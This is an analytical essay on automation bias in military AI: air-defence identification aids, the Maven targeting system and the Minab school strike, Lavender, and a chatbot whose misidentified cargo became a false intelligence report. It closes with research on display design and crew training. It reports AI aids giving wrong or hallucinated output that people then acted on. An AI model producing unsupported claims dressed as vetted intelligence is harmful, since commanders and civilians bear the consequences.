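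The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the initial findings, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), one source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American aircraft flying towards them. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* noted that Reuters had not been able to verify the report independently.

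The press has since stated the claim more firmly than official documents have. Army Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the jets. But the October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses to "friendly fire", citing CENTCOM, and does not identify who fired. In December, Bickerton (2026), in *US F-16 crashes near Iran*, still described the loss as an "apparent" friendly-fire incident. The most likely explanation is still that the fighter pilot shot down the jets, but the evidence for this is anonymous accounts of early findings.

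Kuwaiti forces had recent reason to fear a missed attack. Less than a day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The port's loudspeaker had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the drone struck. The article doesn't say that an automated aid prompted the announcement, so this may not strictly have been an omission error. But it illustrates how a missing detection can make people under attack believe they are safe, which is the opposite of the danger on Gettysburg, where a missing reply could make a friend look like an enemy. The attack could also have lowered the response criterion of anyone defending Kuwait the next morning.

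New Lines Magazine usefully asked whether all three jets had failed to answer IFF queries or the fault was at the receiving end. If each transponder failed independently on one flight in 100, all three would fail on the same flight only once in a million. A shared cause is far more likely, such as incorrect codes, a fault in the equipment that sends the queries, or a pilot who never queried the jets. Only the last could be mainly a human error. Until investigators say what information the pilot had, the incident is not evidence for or against decision aids.

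### The cases compared

The table sorts the main cases by whether the aid was right and whether the operator followed it. Gettysburg is hard to classify because "unknown" was not a false description of the jets, but the aid had failed to show that they were friendly. Public accounts also do not establish whether a person or the software first labelled one of them a missile. Inquiries and newspapers concentrate on disasters and narrow escapes, and rarely cover correct advice that a crew followed without incident, which is probably by far the most common combination. The table therefore cannot show how often each combination occurs.

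| Case | What the aid showed | Was the aid right? | Did the operator follow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, nine missiles, 2003 | Incoming ballistic missiles | Yes | Yes | No damage or deaths among coalition forces |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian-compatible IFF code | Yes, but it left the identification to the crew | No, the crew reported a military code and a descent | Airliner shot down, 290 killed |
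| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | No | Yes | Two killed |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | No | Partly, the director meant only to ready the launchers | One killed |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | No | No | No retaliation |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown" aircraft | No, it failed to show that they were friendly | The crew treated the missing identity as evidence of a threat | One jet lost, one narrowly missed |
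| Kuwait, 2026 | Not published | Not known | Not known | Three jets lost, no deaths |

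## AI systems that sift intelligence and propose targets

The crews on USS Gettysburg and in the Patriot batteries had to identify objects that were already approaching. Staff who plan air strikes have to search for targets, and they receive far more satellite images, intercepted communications and written reports than anyone can review. Several armed forces now give these staff software that merges the data and proposes what to strike.

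The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that it combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. The Pentagon's Project Maven began with software that classified objects in drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the team then pushed for a shared digital battlefield map with built-in AI, and that some of his colleagues opposed the idea. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude by the 2026 war with Iran.

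An air-defence aid classifies a track from a few measurements, such as speed, height and IFF replies. A building has no transponder, and its identity depends on its use, which can change while its coordinates stay the same. The evidence is also more varied. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* lists sensor returns, intercepted signals, human sources, and commercial and open-source information, and warns that combining them carries risks. A summary may include a false item from a weak source alongside reliable ones without distinguishing them.

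A Patriot operator sees a symbol, while a targeting officer may see a ranked list or a paragraph of text. Software that applies a threshold can misclassify an object. A language model can also hallucinate, which means writing a plausible statement that its sources do not support.

Unlike a crew facing ballistic missiles, a staff planning air strikes can still do its job without AI, only more slowly. Its overload is also partly its own commanders' choice, because they decide how many targets to strike and by when, whereas the enemy decides how many missiles an air-defence crew must handle.

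### From a satellite image to an approved strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a long building beside a naval base. An imagery analyst, or software that recognises objects, marks it as a possible weapons store. Someone then enters the building's position and supposed purpose in a target database. The main American database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder.

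When a campaign approaches, staff load the entry into a system such as Maven along with many others. The software shows it on a map with other data about the location and helps staff rank it according to the operation's aims. Targeting specialists, lawyers and operational commanders then review it, and a commander decides whether to strike. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

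Suppose the navy gave up the building years ago and it became a clinic. The later steps might not reveal the change, because the coordinates are correct and the lawyers assess the legality of striking a weapons store, which is what the entry describes. Only someone who goes back to the raw data, for instance by looking at a recent image, is likely to notice. Approvals from people who haven't checked the raw data add no evidence that the entry is correct, however many people approve it.

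### How the overload moves from finding targets to checking them

Software can speed up the search for targets much more easily than it can speed up this kind of check. In an invented example, a staff has 200 working hours a day to check the software's proposals, one in ten of which is wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that shorter checks catch fewer mistakes and that the staff approves every correct proposal.

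| Proposals a day | Time to check each | Mistakes caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 hours | 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2 hours | 90% | 1 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, and a person looks at every proposal. The share of wrong targets rises because the number of checkers does not grow with the number of proposals. How quickly the checkers' accuracy would fall in a real headquarters is unknown, so the drop to 50 per cent may be too steep or too gentle.

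War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a figure often given for the start of the Iran war, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target, because many people can work at once and planners can prepare a list before the war begins. If 42 people worked for 24 hours without a break, each of the 1,000 targets could get an hour of one person's time. A large headquarters could probably find that many staff, but they would have to know how to do the work. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

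War on the Rocks also points out that questioning the software's reasoning can use up the time the software saves. Another of its concerns is that the software may determine which options a commander sees. Checking the proposed targets would not reveal a better option that the software had left out. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions.

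### Claims about time and evidence about errors

Most published claims of benefit concern speed. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said machine-learning software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes on 2 February 2024, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. A Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times cites people involved in a Pentagon inquiry who said that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

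An official at US Transportation Command said that a tool in Maven summarised the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, work that had kept four or five people busy for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no independent confirmation of the official's figures. Summarising the command's own flights is also much easier to get right than working out what a foreign building is for.

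None of these claims includes an error rate. Saving time can reduce errors if staff use it for checking, but commanders can also use it to strike more targets. In the table above, a staff that used the software to save hours and kept to ten proposals a day would make very few mistakes.

In the closest thing these accounts offer to a comparison of quality, the software did worse than people. Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, said that a recommendation engine tested in exercises in late 2023 "frequently fell short" of humans in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon, according to Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024). She gave no numbers, and AI has improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to current systems. Moore added that people checked every step and that mistakes tended to be "pretty obvious". That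 may be true of a badly chosen weapon, but an out-of-date database entry is harder to notice because it looks much like a current one.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 had a more useful design, because they compared people with and without machine-generated options. The Air Force reported that the software produced options much faster than people did, although a general involved in the programme said that not all were workable. Having more options sooner does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Suppose a staff alone produces three workable options, and software adds 27, of which 20 are workable. An officer who can recognise the seven bad ones has 20 more good options to choose from, but an officer who chooses at random will pick a bad one 23 per cent of the time and would have done better with only the staff's three.

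### Lavender and the 10 per cent error rate

The most widely reported error rate for a system of this kind comes from Gaza. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to identify Hamas members as targets. Personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), which argues for binding limits on such weapons, says that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying a target.

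These are allegations, and the Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as militants. It says its systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Whether a system "identifies" militants or only helps an analyst do so is partly a question of wording. The dispute over how long analysts spent reviewing each target is more important, and outsiders could settle it only with records of individual reviews.

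Even if the 10 per cent figure is correct, its meaning depends on what it is a percentage of. It most naturally means that one in ten of the people the system marked were not Hamas members. It could also mean something much worse, that the system wrongly marked one in ten of all the non-members it assessed. If a system with that false-alarm rate assessed 1,000 people, of whom 30 were members, and found 90 per cent of the members, it would mark 27 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so 78 per cent of those it marked would not be members.

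On the first reading, a review that only confirmed the system's choices would leave the error rate at the software's own 10 per cent. Neither article gives the error rate for analysts working without the system, which is needed to tell whether the system increased errors. Even a lower error rate might not have meant fewer deaths. If analysts alone had proposed 100 people and been wrong 15 per cent of the time, they would have made 15 mistakes, whereas software that proposed 1,000 people and was wrong 10 per cent of the time would have made 100. The error rate also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in a strike on someone the system had identified correctly.

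### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

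Much of the public account of the cause comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. Many newspapers have repeated this account, but they rely on the same interviews and do not independently confirm it.

According to this account, the school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the American target database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main database.

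Outdated data are therefore the likely cause, but the age of the pictures may not have been the main problem. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If they were sharp enough, images from 2019 should already have shown the walls and the football pitch. In that case, the more serious failure was that people reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting its label in the database.

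Maven's role is less clear. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. The officials do not say whether the software or a person gave it that priority. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Both accounts can be true if Maven helped rank a target that people had listed long before. Staff working without Maven would have started from the same false entry.

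Maven may still have made the mistake harder to catch. The officials said some Centcom personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven could not flag such problems at the time, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was sound, and staff who relied on the lack of a warning made an omission error. Palantir's reply and the officials' criticism can both be right, because software can work as intended and still lead its users to check less.

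Other changes at Centcom make Maven's effect hard to isolate. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left less time to finalise the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, or whether Centcom carried out the optional vetting.

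A slower process might have caught the mistake, but earlier reviews had missed it for years, even without a war about to start. The evidence supports the conclusion that a false database entry made the strike possible and that haste and thin staffing made the error less likely to be noticed. Over-reliance on Maven is another plausible cause, but so far the only evidence for it comes from anonymous officials.

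After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well they work without knowing how many real errors they missed and how many sound targets they flagged. An obvious test would be to run them on the data that Maven held before 28 February. They might detect the football pitch, but they could hardly use the analyst's note from 2019 if it were still in a separate system.

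The official findings remain incomplete. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's non-binding report found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The duty to verify targets applies whether or not a staff uses AI, so the mission's finding on verification does not establish what Maven contributed.

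Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to delay its release until after the elections, while the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, said the causes of the strike had still not been stated.

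### How a chatbot's mistake became an intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN in September, relying on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

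An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the report. This probably made the error much more believable, although the evidence was no better than before. Readers of a standard report normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, whereas someone who reads an answer in a chat window knows where it came from and may have some idea how often such answers are wrong.

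Suppose, for illustration, that standard reports are right 95 per cent of the time and chatbot answers to this kind of question are right 70 per cent of the time. A commander who mistakes a reformatted chatbot answer for a standard report will expect a 5 per cent chance of error when the real chance is 30 per cent. Repetition can add to this overconfidence, because an officer who receives the same report from three headquarters may think that three sources agree.

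Keating calls the analyst's reliance on the chatbot a textbook example of automation bias. It may well have been, since the analyst had the cargo information that the chatbot misread. But it is unclear from the published accounts what the analyst checked, or whether the mistake could have been spotted from the material at hand. The term fits the officers who planned the boarding less well, because they may not have known that AI was involved, in which case they were trusting a colleague's report, as officers have to do every day.

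Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had prepared it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The Indian Express says more experienced analysts found the error by checking the underlying information, but Keating writes that CNN's report does not make clear how it was discovered.

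In some ways, a mistake was easier to catch in the planned boarding than in the Minab strike. The boarding was a single operation against a ship from a nuclear power, so senior people were likely to give it individual attention. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day. Staff who look closely only at unusual or politically dangerous cases will tend to miss errors in cases that look routine.

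Human analysts also misread cargo lists. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. This is a reasonable explanation of how errors might become more common, but it doesn't show how many there have been. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and others said that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how analysts must verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it.

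### What the missing records prevent anyone from measuring

Measuring whether AI makes wrong strikes more or less common requires knowing which strikes used it, and the American military has said that it cannot always tell. In February 2024, a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that AI had helped with targeting for the strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, and The Independent asked about the case, Centcom replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in that strike. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* suggests that he is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted air strike, but this cannot be confirmed without a record of whether AI was used.

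Suppose a campaign includes 1,000 strikes, staff used AI for half of them, and 40 hit the wrong target. If nobody recorded which strikes used AI, the total cannot be used to tell whether AI reduced mistakes. All 40 mistakes could have occurred in strikes that used AI, which would mean an error rate of 8 per cent with AI and zero without it. They could also have all occurred in the other strikes, or be split between the two groups.

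To judge whether these systems reduce error, researchers would need the software's proposals, the staff's responses and the true nature of each target, as in missile defence. A list of AI-assisted strikes would omit the rejected proposals, which are particularly important. If the software proposed 1,200 targets and the staff correctly rejected 150, their review was valuable, but those 150 decisions left no damage for an outside investigator to find.

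Outside investigators therefore have to work from the harm they can see. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased after the AI was introduced. This counts against any simple claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it does not establish that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes, their locations and the rules for approving them can also change at the same time.

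Comparing staffs that use Maven with staffs that don't may become harder with time. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use it, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. If nearly every staff uses the software, few unaided staffs will remain for comparison. Future studies would then have to rely on exercises in which some teams work without it and the organisers know what every target is.

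## Design and training that change the error rate

Real campaigns seldom include a comparison group, so most of the evidence about how to reduce errors comes from simulators. Designers can change what an aid displays, trainers can teach operators where it fails, and commanders can require checks before anyone acts. These remedies all take time, either at the console or in the months beforehand, so one that works for a planning staff may be useless to a missile crew.

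### Organising information or recommending an action

An aid that organises information might plot a track's height and list the evidence about its identity. An aid that recommends an action goes further and tells the operator to fire or hold. The recommendation saves time but gives the operator less reason to study the evidence. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2002) in which people checked the underlying information less carefully when the automation offered choices of action.

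In a simulated battlefield task, wrong advice from either kind of unreliable aid also led people to choose the right engagement less often, but the drop was larger with the aid that recommended decisions.

Which design produces fewer errors overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose operators with a recommending aid make the wrong decision in 1 per cent of cases when the aid is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. With an aid that only organises information, the figures are 4 and 30 per cent. For every 1,000 decisions, the totals would be:

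| Share of cases in which the aid is wrong | Errors with a recommendation | Errors with organised information |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 40 | 53 |
| 9% | 63 | 63 |
| 20% | 128 | 92 |

These rates are invented, but any two designs with this pattern have a crossover point. A designer who tests only with correct advice will always prefer the recommendation.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how performance changed as the degree of automation rose. Each experiment compared at least two degrees. The degree was higher if the automation covered a later stage of the task or left the person less to do within a stage.

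| Measure | All the experiments with data | Those that went from analysis to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions when a breakdown would have serious consequences. People also tended to find the work easier with more automation, though this correlation was weak (−0.24) and two of the 12 experiments that measured it found the opposite.

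### How far the rule holds

The second row of that table covers automation that stops altogether, leaving people to do the task by hand. An air-defence aid that labels an airliner as a missile is still running, and the operator may not know that anything is wrong. In the meta-analysis, following wrong advice counted as a sign of poor situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening). The correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was only −0.29. Of 11 experiments, four found no effect and two found better awareness with more automation.

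The −0.90 figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it appears to rest on only two experiments by overlapping teams, judging from the results the meta-analysis lists for each experiment. One is the life-support study by Manzey and colleagues, in which more automation left students worse at diagnosing faults by hand but apparently no more likely to accept its wrong advice.

None of the 18 experiments gave people practice with failures beforehand, and most used students, so trained crews might lose less when the automation fails. Experts showed much the same pattern, but only three experiments tested them.

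Jamieson and Skraaning object to the whole approach, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot reliably predict performance in a setting such as a control room. They would rather study complex systems directly and derive design principles from what they find. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a Patriot battery as if they were engineering constants. It is a weaker reason to ignore the correlations, because armed forces have to choose a design before they have much experience of it in war.

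Whether an aid gives information or recommends a decision may also matter less than how much work it saves. In one search task, people wore headsets that pointed them to an object with an arrow, marked it on a small map or displayed a picture of it, without recommending a decision. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture. But among people whose cues were wrong on 17 per cent of trials, the most effective cue was also the one they followed most blindly, so leaving out recommendations is not enough to remove over-reliance.

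Leaving the last step to operators seems to help them stay attentive. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots with a computer that found and identified the target while they kept control of weapon release. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than under full automation. This suggests they were more alert, but it is weak evidence about whether they would have noticed a wrong target.

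Recommending actions probably makes an aid's wrong advice more harmful, but how much varies a lot between tasks. There is better evidence that people who rely on automation for a whole task become worse at doing it themselves.

### Telling operators how often the aid is right

Operators who know how reliable an aid is should be able to judge how much to rely on it. For example, a soldier whose rifle-mounted aid recognises 60 per cent of friends should be slower to fire after an "unknown" reply than one whose aid recognises 90 per cent.

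Researchers can measure reliance on a target identification aid by how far a person's response criterion shifts after each reply from the aid. If a soldier shoots at "unknown" targets just as readily however reliable the aid is, the soldier is not taking its reliability into account.

In the experiments described earlier, Dzindolet's students made little use of their aid's reliability figure, and warning Bryant and Smith's participants about the late map did not help. But people sometimes respond to such figures. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), who told participants the aid's reliability before each block of decisions. Participants rejected more correct advice in the low-reliability blocks and accepted more wrong advice in the high-reliability blocks.

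That is roughly what a sensible person would do with a single average, but it replaces one kind of error with the other and doesn't help anyone recognise which advice is wrong. For that, operators need to know when the aid fails, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such guidance. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on other researchers' work, call the goal situation-specific trust, meaning that crews rely on the automation where tests have found it dependable and question it elsewhere.

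Telling crews about a system's limits adds almost no work at the console, but identifying those limits is expensive. Hawley and colleagues say developers would have to test the system at its limits and be "brutally honest" about the results. They also doubt whether even well-prepared operators could apply this knowledge during an engagement.

### Displaying confidence and reasons

A live display of the aid's confidence in each case could reduce some errors. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes correct.

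Suppose an aid chooses between two options and is right in 90 per cent of cases when highly confident and 60 per cent when less confident, with equal numbers of each. An operator who always follows the aid will be right 75 per cent of the time, but one who picks the other option whenever the aid is less confident will be right only 65 per cent of the time. An operator whose own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time could reach 80 per cent by following the aid when it is highly confident and relying on their own judgement when it is less so.

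*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested, with 131 students, the effects of showing an aid's confidence and reasons. The aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others might discover the vehicle. Its recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each one. Each student made 100 decisions with a basic display and 100 with one that also showed how the aid had calculated its recommendation, including the expected effects of conditions such as rain. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

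When the advice came with reasons, students used it more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding. The confidence label made no overall difference. When it showed lower confidence, students caught more of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the correct advice, and they took longer.

This contrasts with the large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference. Explanations may have helped the students because they could check the aid's reasoning against a map and a list of conditions. An explanation that the operator can't check mainly makes the advice more persuasive. Even in tasks like this one, explanations don't always help. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people with a more transparent aid rejected less of its wrong advice, and in two other studies the benefit came mostly from people accepting correct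 advice.

The 25-second limit suggests that people can read a well-designed explanation quickly, which is encouraging for military use. But the students handled one mission at a time and were not under fire. Six tracks needing 25 seconds each would take two and a half minutes. The Navy's tests of its prototype display after Vincennes used many tracks at once but did not measure this kind of accuracy.

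### Retraining Patriot crews

Of the training remedies, practice with failures has the clearest laboratory support. In the life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early on were less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. The early failure led them to do some extra checking, which they had time for.

It is hard to show missile crews enough of an aid's errors in training when the aid rarely errs. An aid that errs once in 100 alerts would need 2,000 alerts to produce 20 errors. To show a crew 20 errors in 100 alerts, trainers have to raise the error rate to one in five, and the crew may then learn to distrust an aid that is nearly always right. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling the crew the real rate and concentrating the errors in the conditions where they actually occur.

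After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" that neglected high-level judgement. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Hawley and colleagues agreed but warned against simply adding the 2003 failures to the syllabus, because crews would learn those cases as another drill and be no better prepared for new ones.

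They also thought crews qualified too soon:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify, as of 2006 |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in charge of a battery's engagements | 8 months |
| US enlisted assistant | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer in the same role | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American assistants' classroom course covered maintenance, while all the Israeli training for these posts was about fighting the air battle. Hawley and colleagues cite research estimating that expertise in a complex job takes at least about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. They don't claim that the Israeli training is the right length. The comparison suggests that the American course is short, but the table contains no error rates, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a longer course would prevent.

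Automation may itself slow learning, because software that filters the data hides the patterns beginners need to see to become experts. This risk is another argument for displays that organise evidence, since operators who work through the evidence every day get practice they will need when the aid is wrong. Hawley and colleagues also ask whether crews should first learn on less automated equipment.

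Sixteen years after the shootdowns, the Army was still working out what to teach. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 Patriot soldiers ranked eight problems by how badly each could affect a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked second to last, with 3.0, although the specialist warrant officers worried about it more than other soldiers did.

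The ranking could mean that automation bias is a minor problem, or that people don't notice it in themselves. Drzymala and colleagues lean towards the view that people don't notice it, because concern seemed to rise with knowledge of the system, but the groups were too small to test this. The top-ranked problem fits the F/A-18 shootdown well, because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready status did not expect the system to fire.

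The researchers proposed seven changes to training, based on interviews and observation. They also examined past evaluation records, but the paper doesn't report the results. Such records are probably the best place to look for an effect on errors. Without those results, or a trial comparing crews given the new training with crews given the old, we don't know whether retraining has reduced the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot crews misidentify.

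### Checks before acting

A second source helps most when it does not share the aid's data, as the earlier calculations with correlated errors showed. Another unit's radar may be such a source.

A neighbouring unit may not answer an identification check in time. If it can recognise 80 per cent of friendly aircraft but replies within 20 seconds only a quarter of the time, the check will save one misidentified friendly aircraft in five. Crews can do better by doing more of the work before an engagement. They can test the IFF equipment at the start of a watch, keep a count of friendly aircraft still in the air, and agree on return routes. These measures take minutes to prepare and only a glance to use during an engagement. They also need upkeep, because a wrong count can be worse than none, as it was on USS Gettysburg.

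Another possible check is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the advice, so that it cannot shape what they notice. In the earlier example, where the operator is right 69 per cent of the time and the aid 84 per cent, the two would agree on about 63 per cent of tracks and be right in 92 per cent of those cases. The operator could then concentrate on the other 37 per cent. This only works if the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, and people who commit to an answer first may cling to it, as most of Dzindolet's students did.

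Judging a dozen tracks at ten seconds each would take two minutes, so the rule would be too slow for a missile raid. It is much better suited to target planning, where an analyst could write down what a building appears to be from a recent image before seeing its label in the database. For the school in Minab, this would have directed attention to the painted walls and the football pitch.

Holding operators accountable for their decisions takes none of their time at the console. Payment and immediate feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but neither is the same as having to justify a decision to a superior, so this is indirect evidence that accountability reduces errors.

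The errors a crew makes also depend on which ones it is held accountable for. Suppose a crew with a sensitivity of 2.0 fires at 16 per cent of friendly aircraft and misses 16 per cent of hostile ones. If its superiors punish only friendly fire, it may demand more evidence before firing. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation would cut shots at friendly aircraft to 7 per cent but increase misses to 31 per cent. Reviewing both kinds of error after an exercise, and explaining why each decision was right or wrong, gives the crew a chance to get better at telling friendly from hostile aircraft instead of only becoming more cautious.

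Reminders to pay attention have worked less well. Skitka's student participants made no fewer errors when they saw an on-screen instruction to verify. In a similar attempt outside the military, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive, but provided no training. American regulators opened a new investigation of the change four months later, and its effect was still unclear when CSET described the case in November 2024.

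Most remedies that still work under severe time pressure are ones completed beforehand, such as training, equipment tests and agreed routes. Radio calls and separate written judgements usually take more time than a missile crew has.

### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

Suppose the same operator has to judge 1,000 tracks one at a time, and 100 are missiles and 900 are friendly aircraft. The software detects 95 of the missiles and wrongly flags 45 of the aircraft as missiles. One design organises the evidence and leaves the decision to the operator. The other uses the same analysis to recommend firing or holding. If the operator doesn't decide in time, the crew doesn't fire.

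Suppose an operator has 20 seconds per track. With organised evidence, the operator finishes only half of the decisions, and in those stops 90 per cent of the missiles and fires at 2 per cent of the aircraft. With a recommendation, the operator finishes every decision, accepts all the genuine alerts and rejects one false alert in five. With 20 minutes, the operator can finish every decision and consult another source under either design, but checks less thoroughly after seeing a recommendation.

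| Time and design | Missiles let through, out of 100 | Friendly aircraft fired at, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, organised evidence | 55 | 9 |
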